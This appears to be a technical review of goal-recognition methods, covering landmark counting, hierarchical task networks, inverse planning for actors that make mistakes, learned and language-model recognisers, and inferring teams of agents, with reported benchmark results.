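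The single-position rule can fail outright in settings other than maps. Suppose an actor loads a gun and later arrives at an airport, and the candidate goals are shooting the ambassador and going on holiday. Being at the airport fits both goals. The gun distinguishes them, but the latest observation doesn't include what the actor is carrying. The rule works only when the latest observation reveals everything that affects the remaining cost of each goal. Position is enough on a map with fixed distances, but in most other settings the observer has to keep the whole sequence of observations and use the extra cost.

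### Counting landmarks

Even the extra cost requires at least one new plan for every goal. A faster approach makes no plans at all and relies on *landmarks*, facts that must be true at some point in every plan for a goal. A parcel that goes by air has to be inside the plane at some moment, whatever else happens on the way. Planning programs were already using landmarks to guide their searches. (Ideas travel in the other direction too: Rosa, Honorio and colleagues (2026), in *Planning as Goal Recognition*, have a planner extend first the partial plans that look most as if they are heading for the goal.)

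Pereira, Oren and Meneguzzi (2019), in *Landmark-Based Approaches for Goal Recognition as Planning*, extract landmarks for each candidate goal once, then measure what share of them the actor has passed. When the observer sees the actor pass one landmark, it also counts all those that have to come earlier, which fills some of the gaps in the record. Finding every landmark is as hard as planning, so the program uses only those it can find quickly.

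In the corridor, every position between the robot and a depot is a landmark for that depot. Counting the starting point, A has eight and B has four. After three steps to the left, the robot has passed half of A's landmarks and a quarter of B's, so A leads. These shares measure progress, not probability, and they never go down. If the robot now walks back to its starting point, A still leads by 50 per cent to 25, although scoring by extra cost would put the depots level again.

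Pereira and colleagues' example shows another weakness. An actor is stacking lettered blocks to spell RED, BED or SAD from top to bottom. At the start, D sits on B, E sits on A, and R stands free on the table. The observer sees the actor make two moves, taking E off A and putting it on D. RED, the true goal, gets the highest landmark score at 66 per cent, followed by SAD at 58 and BED at 54.

Extra cost ranks the words differently from the landmark count. RED and BED each take six moves, and both observed moves belong to the shortest plan for either word, so both words have an extra cost of zero. SAD has an extra cost of 2, because the actor would have to take E off D again to make room for A. RED leads BED in the landmark count because the R block was already free before the actor did anything. The count also places SAD above BED, although the second move helps to build BED and hinders SAD.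 A second version of the landmark score gives less weight to landmarks that several goals share. It widens RED's lead, with RED at 58 per cent, SAD at 44 and BED at 42, but still places SAD above BED.

Across thousands of problems in 15 settings, landmark counting took at most about 0.7 seconds, and the 2010 method took up to about 1,200. A method counts as correct whenever the true goal is among its answers, so its accuracy has to be read alongside the number of goals it returns. On block-stacking problems with 20 candidate goals, landmark counting returned about one goal per problem and was right 40 per cent of the time with a tenth of the actions, 65 per cent with half, and 100 per cent with all of them. When it also returned every goal within 20 percentage points of the top-scoring one, its accuracy rose to 86 per cent with a tenth of the actions, but it returned about nine of the 20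 goals. With half the actions, it was right 99 per cent of the time and returned about six.

The 2010 method scored 41 and 84 per cent on those problems while returning even more goals, and Pereira and colleagues conclude that landmarks are often more accurate as well as faster. But the 2010 method's average running time there exceeded their 20-minute limit, so many of its searches probably never finished. On Ramírez and Geffner's own Block Words problems, with an optimal planner and enough time, it never missed the true word, so the comparison shows which method does better under a time limit. When the observer saw 30 per cent of the actions or less, the accuracy of landmarks was in most settings similar to that of the other methods or worse, because few landmarks fell within the part the observer saw.

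One compromise is to use landmark counts to discard unlikely goals, then run the planner on the rest. In a delivery setting with every action visible, this reduced the 2010 method's time from 945 seconds to 196 and raised its accuracy from 46 per cent to 96. But on the block-stacking problems with half the actions visible, it reduced accuracy from 84 per cent to 52, because the filter often discarded the true goal.

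### Goals that break down into tasks

The methods so far treat a plan as a flat list of actions, such as picking up an onion, chopping it and heating a pot. People watching a cook tend to see these actions as one larger task, "making soup". A *hierarchical task network* represents this structure by listing large tasks and the alternative ways of splitting each into smaller tasks, down to single actions. The candidate goals are then tasks, such as "make soup", and only plans that follow one of the listed breakdowns count.

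Höller and colleagues brought planning-based recognition to these networks in 2018, but their program only checks whether a task could explain the observations, and returns the explanation with the lowest-cost plan. *A Probabilistic Framework for Hierarchical Goal Recognition* (Zhang, Ip and colleagues, 2026) adds probabilities. In its model, the actor picks a breakdown for each task by the exponential rule, so lower-cost breakdowns are more probable. The actor then performs the resulting actions in a random order, except where one action must come before another, and the observer sees part of the sequence. For each candidate, a planner supplies a plan that includes the observations and the plan the actor would otherwise have followed, and the program divides the probability of the first by that of the second. This applies the idea behind extra cost to probabilities that reflect the structure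 of the task.

The division can change which goal is ranked first. Suppose one task has a plan costing 4 and another costing 6, a second task has a single plan costing 7, and the observations fit only the plans costing 6 and 7. Höller and colleagues' program selects the first task, because 6 is less than 7. But an actor with the first task would have passed up a plan costing 2 less, while an actor with the second would have followed the only plan available. Measured by extra cost with β = 1, the second task is more probable by a factor of *e*^2, or about 7 to 1.

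Zhang and colleagues tested their program on a kitchen in which the cook may be preparing any of more than 1,000 meals, built from 5 starters, 30 main dishes and 5 desserts. These are the results when no action in the observed part was missing:

| Share of the plan seen | Höller and colleagues' answer correct | Zhang and colleagues' top answer correct | True meal in their top three |
|---|---|---|---|
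| 20% | 6.0% | 10.5% | 19.8% |
| 40% | 32.6% | 44.0% | 71.8% |
| 60% | 80.9% | 75.5% | 97.4% |
| 80% | 91.5% | 80.3% | 96.3% |

The new program's top answer is better than the older program's early on but worse later. A simplified version that used only plan costs did almost exactly as well as the older program at every stage, so the early gain and later loss both come from the more detailed model of how tasks unfold. The loss may arise because this model prefers the shorter plan when two fit equally well, which would make the program less likely to infer that a cook is making all three courses.

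Early accuracy is also limited by which meals the program scores. Running the planner twice for each of 1,000 meals would take too long, so the program first collects up to five meals with short plans that fit the observations, and scores only those. With a fifth of the plan visible, the true meal was among them just 22 per cent of the time, so better scoring could not have raised accuracy above that figure.

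The probabilities also allow for actions that don't belong to the task. Suppose a cook making soup picks up a plate, and no listed way of making soup involves a plate. Höller and colleagues' program would reject soup, while the new model would only make it less probable. To handle such actions, the observer needs a planner that can insert extra actions into a task's breakdown, and the few that exist work only under restrictions. Without one, the observer can score only tasks whose listed breakdowns include every observed action.

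## Recognising the goals of actors that make mistakes

The scoring methods allow for an actor's mistakes only by treating less efficient plans as less probable. But many mistakes follow a pattern. Actors set off before they have thought a problem through, turn back for something they forgot, get stuck, or take the same roundabout route every morning. An observer who treats these mistakes as random error can become very confident of the wrong goal.

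### Mistakes that follow a pattern

Suppose the robot in the corridor wants depot B but takes three steps to the left. If β = 1 and the robot chooses each step separately, a wrong step has a probability of 12 per cent, and three in a row have a probability of 0.17 per cent. If the robot instead plans three steps at a time and gets one plan in eight wrong, the same three steps have a probability of 12.5 per cent. The odds for A over B are 403 to 1 under the first model and only 7 to 1 under the second. An observer who uses the first model on a robot that plans three steps at a time will overestimate the odds for A, because they count one planning mistake as three separate mistakes.

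Ramírez and Geffner's formula makes a worse error when an actor reaches a dead end, because it rules out the goal the actor was pursuing. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) describes a maze in which an actor wants one of three coloured gems. Doors block the way, and each key works only once. In one run the actor wants the blue gem, which is behind two doors. It uses its only key on the first door without collecting the two keys it needed, and can no longer reach the gem. No plan that includes these actions reaches the blue gem, so the formula gives that goal a likelihood of zero.

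A fixed bias can mislead an observer even when the actor takes an efficient route. Elhadad and colleagues describe a person who leaves home for either a grocery store to the north-east or a workplace to the south-east. Two routes to the store take equally long, but the person nearly always goes north first, through a park. One day the person sets off east. An observer who considers only distance would still think the store and the workplace equally likely. But if this person starts east on one in ten trips to the store and half of the trips to work, the odds are 5 to 1 in favour of work.

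To recognise an actor's goal, the observer only needs to predict how the actor would behave under each candidate goal, including any flaws in the actor's planning. The observer doesn't need to know whether this person loves the park or has just never tried the other road. That distinction matters for estimating what the person values, but behaviour alone provably cannot separate planning flaws from preferences.

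### Modelling how the actor plans

Inverse planning makes separate assumptions about how the world works, how the actor plans, and which goals are likely, so an observer can change whichever one is wrong. In the mazes that Baker and colleagues used, the actor can move in eight directions or stay put. Moving straight and staying put each have a cost of 1, while moving diagonally has a cost of √2. For each candidate goal, the program calculates the expected cost of reaching it from every square, and the exponential rule turns these costs into a probability for each move.

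Baker and colleagues varied the assumption about goals. In their example, a woman walking down a street stops, turns round and runs the other way. She may be behaving erratically, which a low β would account for. She may have changed her mind, or she may have posted a letter and be hurrying to her next errand. To explain these last two cases, the observer needs a prior that lets goals change or includes subgoals on the way to a final goal.

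A prior that allows goals to change helps with the robot that takes two steps towards B and then two steps back. If the observer assumes a 10 per cent chance before each step that the robot has switched depots, the probability of A is about 89 per cent instead of 50, because older evidence counts for less. If the goal can change completely at every step, only the latest movement matters. Baker and colleagues used that extreme version as a simple alternative to full inverse planning. They compared the models with the judgments of people who watched animated mazes and either inferred the actor's goal, during or after its walk, or predicted what it would do next. The results supported the view that people infer goals roughly rationally, using different notions of a goal in different settings.

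However, an actor who turns back hasn't always changed its mind. In another run through the gem maze, the actor wants the blue gem throughout, picks up one key, and then has to go back for a second. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues handle this by changing the assumption about planning. Their actor works in short bursts:

1. It draws a search budget at random, which limits how many situations it can consider before it has to act. With their usual settings, the average is 38.
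2. It searches for a route to its goal, preferring situations that look cheap. The estimate for each situation is the cost of getting there plus a rough guess at the cost of the rest. The preference is noisy, so the search sometimes follows a poor lead.
3. When the budget runs out, the actor carries out the partial plan it has, even if that plan stops well short of the goal.
4. It plans again when the partial plan ends or something unexpected happens.

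The actor plans with some randomness but then follows its plan faithfully. One bad search can produce several bad moves in a row, as with the robot that plans three steps at a time.

The observer can't consider every plan such an actor might make, so *Sequential Inverse Plan Search* (SIPS) tracks a limited number of guesses. Each guess pairs a goal with a partial plan and has a weight. When the actor moves, SIPS gives more weight to the guesses that predicted the move and less to the others. If a few guesses hold most of the weight, it copies them and drops those with little weight. It extends a guess's plan only when the actor reaches the end of it, so it never solves the whole maze for every goal in advance.

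In the corridor, the observer might start with ten guesses at the robot's plan for each depot. Nine of the A guesses begin with a step left, and so does one of the B guesses, in which the search went badly. If the robot steps left, the odds become 9 to 1 in favour of A. If all ten remaining guesses continue left for two more steps, seeing the robot take those steps doesn't change the odds. An observer who assumed a separate chance of a slip at each step would instead multiply the odds by 7.4 each time.

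(A program that drops guesses can lose the right one. SIPS therefore has an optional repair step, which brings back goals close to the actor's present position or plans again from the point where a guess went wrong. The main accuracy tests did without it.)

In the run where the actor goes back for a key, SIPS first rates the yellow gem as the most likely goal, then switches to blue once the actor turns round. Its inferences had a correlation of 0.99 with the guesses of eight people who watched the same run, compared with 0.80 for a standard noisy-action model. The noisy-action model still rated yellow as most likely after the actor had turned back, because it treats undoing earlier moves as fairly ordinary noise. Over ten runs, six of them inefficient or failed, the correlation with people's guesses was 0.89 for SIPS and 0.51 for the noisy-action model. This gap is large, although the pilot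 study was small.

The accuracy results are more mixed. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared SIPS with two versions of the noisy-action model. The practical version samples situations at random to work out how an actor would behave under each goal. The "oracle" version concentrates on the situations that will occur in the test runs, which no real observer could know in advance. The table shows how often each method ranked the true goal first after a quarter and after three quarters of a run.

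| Setting (number of goals) | SIPS | Practical noisy-action model | Oracle noisy-action model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi picking up a passenger (3) | 53% → 67% | 33% → 92% | 42% → 86% |
| Gem maze (3) | 74% → 74% | 33% → 33% | 44% → 80% |
| Block Words (5) | 78% → 91% | 42% → 56% | 73% → 96% |
| Attacks on servers (20) | 65% → 87% | 5% → 5% | 94% → 100% |

In the gem maze and the server setting, the practical version never did better than guessing because its calculations didn't converge. It spent nearly an hour preparing for the maze, where SIPS needed about three seconds. The oracle version, which shows what the noisy-action assumption can do when computation isn't the obstacle, beat SIPS in all four settings by the last quarter of a run. So the case for modelling short-burst planning rests mainly on speed, on better early guesses in three of the four settings, and on the kinds of failure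 that people handle well. SIPS also had an advantage in this test because the short-burst model it uses, with the same settings, generated the inefficient runs.

SIPS still inferred goals reasonably well when the actor differed from its model. Three quarters of the way through runs by five people, it ranked the true goal first 79 per cent of the time in the gem maze and 73 per cent in Block Words. It did worst, at 43 per cent, on block-stacking actors who judged their progress only by how many parts of the goal were already in place. Such actors behave so haphazardly that any observer would struggle to infer their goals.

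Modelling the actor's planning is the right choice when the observer knows the rules of the actor's world, has few records of the actor's behaviour, and expects its mistakes to come from limited foresight. It also suits an assistant meant to step in before a plan fails, since the assistant has to recognise a goal that the actor is about to miss. But planning in short bursts doesn't explain why a walker prefers the route through the park to an equally short one, so the observer has to learn that habit from the walker's past behaviour.

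### Learning how the actor behaves

Researchers had built programs that learn to recognise goals before anyone used such programs to model bad habits. In 2022 Amado, Mirsky and Meneguzzi treated goal recognition as reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn reward. Their method, GRAQL, practises reaching each candidate goal in a simulator and builds a table for each goal, estimating the eventual reward from every action in every state. The exponential rule converts each table into action probabilities, and the recogniser picks the goal whose probabilities are closest to the observed actions. A later method, DRACO, trains a neural network for each goal instead of a table, so it can also handle continuous movements such as those of a robot arm.

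With GRAQL and DRACO, the observer doesn't have to write down what every action does. But training rewards efficiency, so each learned table or network describes an actor that is good at reaching its goal. Both methods therefore still assume that the actor is near-optimal, and they get a biased actor's goal wrong for the same reason planner-based methods do.

GRAIL, by Elhadad and colleagues, learns from recordings of actors pursuing known goals. It trains one *policy* for each candidate goal, meaning a rule that gives an action for every state, and it trains the policy to do what the recorded actor did. The simplest version, behavioural cloning, learns to predict the recorded action in each state. Another version trains the policy against a second program that tries to tell its behaviour from the recordings, until the two are hard to tell apart. A third also learns a reward function that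 would explain the recordings. To recognise a goal, all three can use the same score:

$$\text{score of } g = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \lVert \pi_g(s_t) - a_t \rVert^2$$

Here *π_g*(*s_t*) is the action that the policy for goal *g* predicts in state *s_t*, *a_t* is the action the actor took, and *T* is the number of observed steps. The score is the negative of the average squared error, so the goal whose policy predicts best gets the highest score. The recogniser does no planning during observation.

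Elhadad and colleagues turned the park example into a test on a 9-by-9 grid with two goals, one to the north-east and one to the south-east. The actor always went north then east to reach the first, and east then south to reach the second. Given 20 to 40 per cent of each path, all three versions of GRAIL identified the goal every time, while GRAQL did about as well as chance. The test is easy for a recogniser that models the actor's habit, because the first move reveals the goal. But it shows that a recogniser can miss obvious evidence if it relies only on which routes are short.

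The next test had six goals and an actor that made pointless about-turns before each move. The F1 scores below combine how often a recogniser's answers are right with how many of the true cases it finds, and a perfect score is 1.

| Actor | Share of path seen | GRAQL | GRAIL, cloning | GRAIL, trained against a second program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes pointless turns | 10% | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.47 |
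| Makes pointless turns | 20% | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| Makes pointless turns | 30% | 0.57 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| Takes shortest path | 10% | 0.51 | 0.37 | 0.58 |
| Takes shortest path | 20% | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.85 |
| Takes shortest path | 30% | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.92 |

Imitation helps most when the actor has a quirk. When the actor is efficient, cloning does worse than GRAQL, and with only two goals GRAQL beats every version of GRAIL. But cloning needed only seven recordings and about five seconds of training per goal, compared with roughly 300 seconds for GRAQL. In a test with a simulated robot arm and four goals, cloning beat DRACO when random noise disturbed the arm's movements, although the recognisers were given only 2 per cent of each movement.

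All of these quirks were artificial, and the actor in each test had the same quirk as the actor in the recordings. A recogniser trained on the park lover would misidentify the goal of a neighbour who prefers the main road. GRAIL can also only recognise goals on a fixed list. It needs recordings for every goal on the list, and the work grows in proportion to the list's length.

Some learned recognisers can take on new goals without starting again. *Online Dynamic Goal Recognition in Gym Environments* (Shamir, Elhadad and colleagues, 2025) splits the work into learning about the environment, receiving a new set of goals, and recognising which one the actor is pursuing. Its software library includes GRAQL and DRACO, which can't practically adapt to new goals, and four methods that can. Some of these four train a single policy that takes the goal as an input, so adding a goal doesn't mean training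 another policy, although somebody still has to specify the new goals.

Learning from behaviour is the right choice when the observer has labelled recordings of this actor, or of others who behave like it, and the list of goals is short and stable. A factory robot working beside the same person every day is in that position. (Learned recognisers also exist for teams, such as MAGR-BB.)

### Asking a language model

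Many observers have neither a formal model of the actor's world nor recordings to learn from. They could instead describe the situation to a language model and ask it to infer the actor's goal, since language models are trained on a large amount of text about what people do and why.

*Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models*, by Gusmão and colleagues, tested this in May 2026 on four standard planning settings, including block stacking and parcel delivery. Each model received the formal description of the setting, the starting state, a list of about 14 candidate goals and the observed actions, but no worked examples. It had to score every goal so that the scores added up to one, name the goal or goals with the top score, and then explain its reasoning. As in the landmark tests, an answer could be correct while naming several goals, so the table also shows the average number named.

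| Recogniser | Correct, 10% of actions seen | Correct, 50% seen | Correct, all seen | Goals named, 10% seen | Goals named, all seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landmark counting | 45% | 69% | 99% | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 67% | 77% | 97% | 4.9 | 1.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 47% | 45% | 79% | 4.6 | 1.3 |
| GPT-4o | 44% | 36% | 45% | 4.1 | 1.8 |
| Qwen 3.5-9B | 3% | 7% | 25% | 0.1 | 0.3 |

GPT-OSS-20B, a small model that anyone can download, beat landmark counting early on, but largely because it named about five goals while landmark counting named one. Five goals picked at random would include the true one about a third of the time. When every action was visible, GPT-OSS-20B nearly matched landmark counting. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, hardly improved with more evidence. It often gave reasons that contradicted its own scores, and it favoured whichever goal came first on the list. Qwen 3.5-9B often returned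 nothing.

Surprisingly, GPT-5.4 lost to GPT-OSS-20B by a wide margin, despite being a much more capable model. Gusmão and colleagues attribute the differences between models to how well each combines evidence as it accumulates. Another likely cause is how much each model reasoned before answering. GPT-OSS-20B produced between 7,000 and 11,000 tokens (pieces of words) per problem, while GPT-5.4 produced about 1,200. The required format put the scores before the explanation, so a model that does little reasoning beforehand has to guess the scores and justify them afterwards. Gusmão and colleagues chose this order deliberately and leave the reverse order to future work. The instructions also didn't mention that actions might be missing from the record, which led some models to call the sequence impossible. The results therefore reflect how these models perform when they have to answer quickly,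 and are poor evidence of the best language models can do.

This benchmark did not single out actors who make mistakes either. *MuMA-ToM* (Shi, Ye and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to doing so. It has 900 multiple-choice questions about 225 scenes, presented partly in video and partly in text, in which two simulated people interact in a home. In one scene, Kevin is looking for a magazine, and Jessica sends him to a cabinet that doesn't contain one. Jessica may be trying to hinder him, or she may be trying to help but be mistaken about where the magazine is. The question includes the premise that she knows what is in the cabinet, which makes the answer definite.

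People answered 93.5 per cent of the questions correctly, while guessing would give 33 per cent. Gemini 1.5 Pro did best of the eight general-purpose models, with 56.4 per cent, and GPT-4o scored 50.6 per cent. On questions about whether someone was helping, hindering or acting independently, no model scored above 46 per cent. Shi and colleagues found that the models often confused deliberate hindering with failed attempts to help.

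### Language models inside inverse planning

Shi and colleagues got far better results from the same models by asking them a different question. Their program, LIMP, uses GPT-4o to state what each possible answer implies about a person's beliefs and goals. It then asks GPT-4o how likely someone with those beliefs and goals would be to act and speak as the person did at each step. The program multiplies these probabilities, as inverse planning does, and picks the answer with the highest result. For example, someone who has just put a potato in the fridge and wants to hinder a housemate who is looking for it is unlikely to say that there is a potato in the fridge. If the person does say so, that is evidence against the goal of hindering.

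LIMP answered 76.6 per cent of the questions correctly. GPT-4o scored only 53.2 per cent even when Shi and colleagues gave it a correct list of everyone's actions, so better vision doesn't explain LIMP's gain. Their explanation is that language models are much better at producing a lie for a character who wants to deceive than at noticing that a character is lying, and inverse planning replaces the second task with the first.

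LIMP always considers the same three things: a person's beliefs about the world, their social goal, and what they think the other person wants. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *AutoToM*, let the language model choose what to consider. AutoToM begins with the latest event and the fewest mental states that might answer the question. If the answer remains uncertain, it adds another mental state or an earlier event. It rates each version of its model by

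$$U = -H - \alpha \lvert M \rvert$$

where *H* is the entropy of the answer, a measure of uncertainty, |*M*| is the number of mental states in the model, and *α* sets the penalty for each one. The program keeps an addition only if it reduces the uncertainty by more than it costs.

In one example, a florist named Kavya sees fresh roses in her shop. A monkey then damages them without her knowledge, and she starts arranging them in a bouquet. AutoToM's first model leaves out her actions, so it gives a 50 per cent probability that she thinks the roses are fresh. Two equally likely answers have an entropy of 0.693, and after the penalty, *U* is −0.733, which is too low for the program to stop. It then adds her goal of making a beautiful bouquet and the fact that she is arranging the roses. Someone with that goal would hardly use roses she knew were damaged, so she must think they are fresh. An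 observer who assumed that Kavya knew about the damage would have to conclude that she wanted to sell a ruined bouquet.

Across five benchmarks, AutoToM using GPT-4o averaged 80.9 per cent, while GPT-4o alone averaged 63.4. When researchers chose by hand which mental states to model, the average was 82.7, so automating that choice lowered the average only slightly. Considering every earlier event made AutoToM slower and less accurate, probably because some of those events were irrelevant. AutoToM also sometimes produced irrelevant explanations and estimated probabilities poorly when several explanations were similar.

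A newer method, PIP-ToM from *Who Knows What* (2026), scores higher. It is built around what each character is in a position to know. The table compares results on MuMA-ToM and on *MMToM-QA* (2024), a benchmark about the beliefs and goals of one person in a home.

| Method | Language model | MuMA-ToM | MMToM-QA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | GPT-4o | 63.6% | 44.0% |
| AutoToM | GPT-4o | 81.4% | 75.5% |
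| PIP-ToM | GPT-4o | 92.6% | 95.0% |
| PIP-ToM | GPT-5.4 | 94.6% | 95.5% |

GPT-4o alone does better here than in Shi and colleagues' test because it received a text summary of each video. PIP-ToM now performs about as well as people on MuMA-ToM. Most of the improvement came from the method. Using GPT-4o and the same text summaries as AutoToM, PIP-ToM scored 11 points higher, and switching to GPT-5.4 added only two more. Goals remain harder to infer than beliefs. On MMToM-QA, PIP-ToM with GPT-5.4 answered 99.7 per cent of the belief questions correctly and 91.3 per cent of the goal questions.

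High scores on these benchmarks don't yet show that a program can infer people's goals in real homes. *Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, points out that such benchmarks rely on synthetic videos of household scenes, and that MuMA-ToM covers only two people and three social goals. The questions are also multiple-choice, so the right answer is always among the options.

A language model is the right choice when the observer has only a description or a video, and common sense can explain the actor's mistakes, such as looking in the wrong cabinet. The evidence favours using the language model to estimate how likely each action is under each goal, then combining the estimates with Bayes' rule. When a formal model is available and the observer sees most of the actions, landmark counting is at least as accurate as the language models tested so far, and takes about three seconds.

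## Recognising teams and goals that concern other agents

If there is a second robot in the corridor, the observer has to work out whether the two robots are working together as well as where each is going. A *team hypothesis* divides the actors into groups and gives each group a goal. Two robots and two depots allow six team hypotheses: a team bound for A, a team bound for B, and four combinations in which each robot chooses a depot independently.

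The number grows quickly with more actors. This table assumes ten candidate goals, any of which any group might pursue.

| Actors | Ways to group them | Team hypotheses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 |
| 2 | 2 | 110 |
| 3 | 5 | 1,310 |
| 4 | 15 | 16,710 |
| 8 | 4,140 | 768,988,710 |

An observer could avoid this growth by recognising each actor's goal separately, but then some behaviour makes no sense. A robot holding a door open seems to have no goal until the observer considers the other robot carrying a crate through it.

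### What gives a team away

Heading for the same place can be weak evidence of teamwork when there are few places to go. Suppose there are two equally likely depots, A and B, and the observer thinks two robots are equally likely to be a team, who will go to the same depot, or strangers, who each choose a depot independently. If both robots walk to A, the odds that they are a team are 2 to 1, because a team would do this half the time and a pair of strangers a quarter of the time. Watching more steps doesn't change the odds, because the extra steps only confirm the destination. With 20 equally likely depots, the odds would be 20 to 1.

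In *Intention Recognition for Multiple Agents*, Zhang, Zeng and Chen (2022) group actors by how similar their progress towards a set of landmarks is, which avoids listing possible teams. But this method finds actors who share a goal, and they may not be a team, as with passengers walking to the same airport gate.

Better evidence comes from actions that succeed only if someone else does their part. *Theory of Minds* (Shum, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2019) studies a game with such actions. Three hunters move around a grid with two stags and two hares. A hare stays still and is worth 1 point to whoever catches it. A stag runs from nearby hunters, and at least two hunters must enter its square at the same time to catch it and share its 20 points. A hunter who walks past a hare to get behind a stag therefore probably expects another hunter to help.

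For each possible grouping, the program computes how a team would move if a single planner controlled all its members and maximised their total points. It finds a lone hunter's best moves by treating the predicted moves of the others as part of the environment. It then uses the exponential rule to convert these plans into probabilities for each move, and Bayes' rule to calculate the probability of each grouping from the observed moves.

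Shum and colleagues showed nine such scenes to 37 people, who rated at three points in each scene how likely each pair of hunters was to be cooperating. The program's ratings closely matched theirs, and a single move was often enough to reveal the teams. In one scene, two hunters seem about to corner a stag until one of them takes a hare at the last moment, and both the people's and the program's ratings changed accordingly. The people's ratings were generally less confident than the program's. In one scene people recognised a team sooner than the program did, and the program's ratings came closer to theirs when it started with a higher probability of cooperation.

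In all nine scenes, though, teammates had to converge on the same square, so a crude rule such as "hunters who approach each other are a team" might have done fairly well too. Shum and colleagues suggest testing the program in scenes where that rule fails, such as ones where one player opens a door for another. They also note that the calculation scales poorly with the number of actors.

### Why the search is hard

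*Multi-Agent Plan Recognition* (Banerjee, Kraemer and Lyle, 2010) proves that part of the difficulty of recognising plans among many actors is inherent in the problem, whatever program is used. The paper describes the record of behaviour as a table, with a column for each actor, a row for each time step and an action in each cell. The observer also has a library of team plans, each a smaller table of actions. An explanation covers every cell of the record exactly once with plans from the library, and the observer wants the explanation with the highest total score.

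Teams can change over time. In one example with four actors and four time steps, actors 1 and 2 form a team for the first step, and actor 4 joins them for the other three. Actor 3 works alone throughout, repeating a two-step routine.

Banerjee and colleagues proved that this problem is *NP-complete* when the number of actors can vary. Checking a proposed explanation is quick, but nobody knows a method that finds one quickly in every case. The proof uses an older puzzle called exact cover. Suppose six people can form only the teams {1, 2, 3}, {3, 4, 5} and {4, 5, 6}, and everyone must be in exactly one team. The answer is {1, 2, 3} and {4, 5, 6}. With hundreds of people and thousands of permitted teams, the puzzle becomes very hard because every choice rules out many others. Giving each person a distinctive sequence of actions and each permitted team a plan turns any such puzzle into a recognition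 problem, so a fast method for recognising teams would also solve exact cover quickly. The recognition problem remains NP-complete even if every plan in the library is for a team of three.

*The Complexity of Multi-Agent Plan Recognition* (Banerjee, Lyle and Kraemer, 2015) shows that the difficulty comes from the number of actors rather than the length of the record. For any fixed number of actors, the time needed grows only as a polynomial in the size of the library and the record. When the number of actors varies, the problem is NP-complete even if the record covers a single time step. Stable teams can make recognition easier, and *New Algorithms and Hardness Results For Multi-Agent Plan Recognition* (Banerjee, Lyle and Kraemer, 2011) gives fast methods for teams that never change and have at most two members.

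NP-completeness describes the worst case, and many real cases are much easier. A search can often discard most team hypotheses without examining them. *Multi-Agent Plan Recognition as Planning (MAPRAP)*, by Argenta and Doyle (2016), did this with a planner in a block-stacking world. In its more aggressive version, the program made about one new plan per goal at each time step, compared with about half a plan with only one actor.

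### Scoring each team separately

MAGR-BB, which Thomas, Ramos and Meneguzzi (2026) present in *Multi-Agent Goal Recognition with Team- and Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, replaces the planner with a learned model of behaviour. Four actors work in two teams of two, and each team has its own workspace with seven blocks. A team's goal is to build a stack of two, three or four particular blocks in a particular order. The number of possible goals for each team is

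$$7 \times 6 \;+\; 7 \times 6 \times 5 \;+\; 7 \times 6 \times 5 \times 4 = 42 + 210 + 840 = 1{,}092$$

Four actors can split into two pairs in three ways, and either pair can be in either workspace, which makes six groupings. Each grouping allows any goal for one team together with any goal for the other, so the number of team hypotheses is

$$6 \times 1{,}092^2 = 7{,}154{,}784$$

The observer has to rank all of these again after every step.

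Learned recognisers for one actor, such as GRAQL, train a separate model for each goal. MAGR-BB trains a single neural network that covers all combinations of team and goal. Its inputs are the state of the world, the identity of the actor about to move, that actor's team, the team's goal, and any moves that teammates have already made in the same time step. Its output is a probability for each action. During training, the network receives the true team and goal and learns to build the stack by trial and error. To recognise teams and goals, the observer gives the network a supposed team and goal and looks up the probability of the action the actor took.

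Suppose actor 1 clears block b while actor 2 is holding block a. To test whether actors 1 and 2 are a team trying to put a on b, the observer assumes that team and goal, takes actor 1's move as given, and works out how probable actor 2's move was. To test whether actor 2 is working with actor 3 instead, the observer changes the team and repeats the calculation with the same recorded events.

The score of a supposed team *T* with a supposed goal *g* is the sum of the logarithms of these probabilities, over all time steps and all members of the team:

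$$S(T, g) = \sum_{t}\sum_{i \in T} \log \pi(a_t^i \mid s_t, T, g, c_t^i)$$

Here π is the network, *a* is the action that actor *i* took at time *t*, *s* is the state of the world, and *c* stands for the moves that teammates had already made. (The program puts a floor under very small probabilities, so that one inexplicable action lowers a score heavily without making it infinitely bad. It also deducts 2 from a team's score if the run ends with the supposed goal unmet.) The score of a whole team hypothesis is then just the sum for its two teams:

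$$S = S(T_1, g_1) + S(T_2, g_2)$$

This addition greatly reduces the computation needed. With six groupings, two teams in each and 1,092 goals per team, the observer needs at most 6 × 2 × 1,092 = 13,104 team scores at each step, and the score of each of the seven million hypotheses is the sum of two of them.

The program can also avoid most of the sums. Suppose it keeps a list of the ten best hypotheses, and the tenth scores −11. Under some other grouping, the best goal for one pair scores −9 and the best goal for the other scores −6. No hypothesis with that grouping can score higher than −15, so the program discards all 1,192,464 of them at once. It can sometimes skip the scoring as well. The logarithm of a probability is never above zero, so each new action can only lower a score or leave it unchanged. If a grouping could score at most −15 at the previous step, it can't score higher now,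 and if the tenth-best score is still above −15, the program doesn't need to run the network for that grouping. For the remaining groupings, it combines each team's best goals first and stops when the totals drop below the tenth-best score. This search is called *branch and bound*, and it finds the same top ten as scoring everything, apart from ties.

Thomas and colleagues tested the program on runs in which a certain share of the steps were random actions. By the end of every run, it had identified the right teams and goals. The table shows how many steps it needed on average.

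| Steps made random | Length of run | Right teams after | Right teams and goals after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% or 5% | 7.0 | 1.6 | 6.4 |
| 10% | 7.4 | 1.6 | 6.8 |
| 20% | 8.4 | 1.6 | 7.2 |

Team membership becomes clear very early, but the goals become clear only very late. Separate workspaces probably explain much of the early success, because an actor who picks up a block in one workspace can't belong to the team in the other. The goals take longer partly because a team that has stacked three blocks may have finished or may be about to add a fourth. An observer who wanted to help or intervene would have only about one step left to act once both the teams and the goals were clear.

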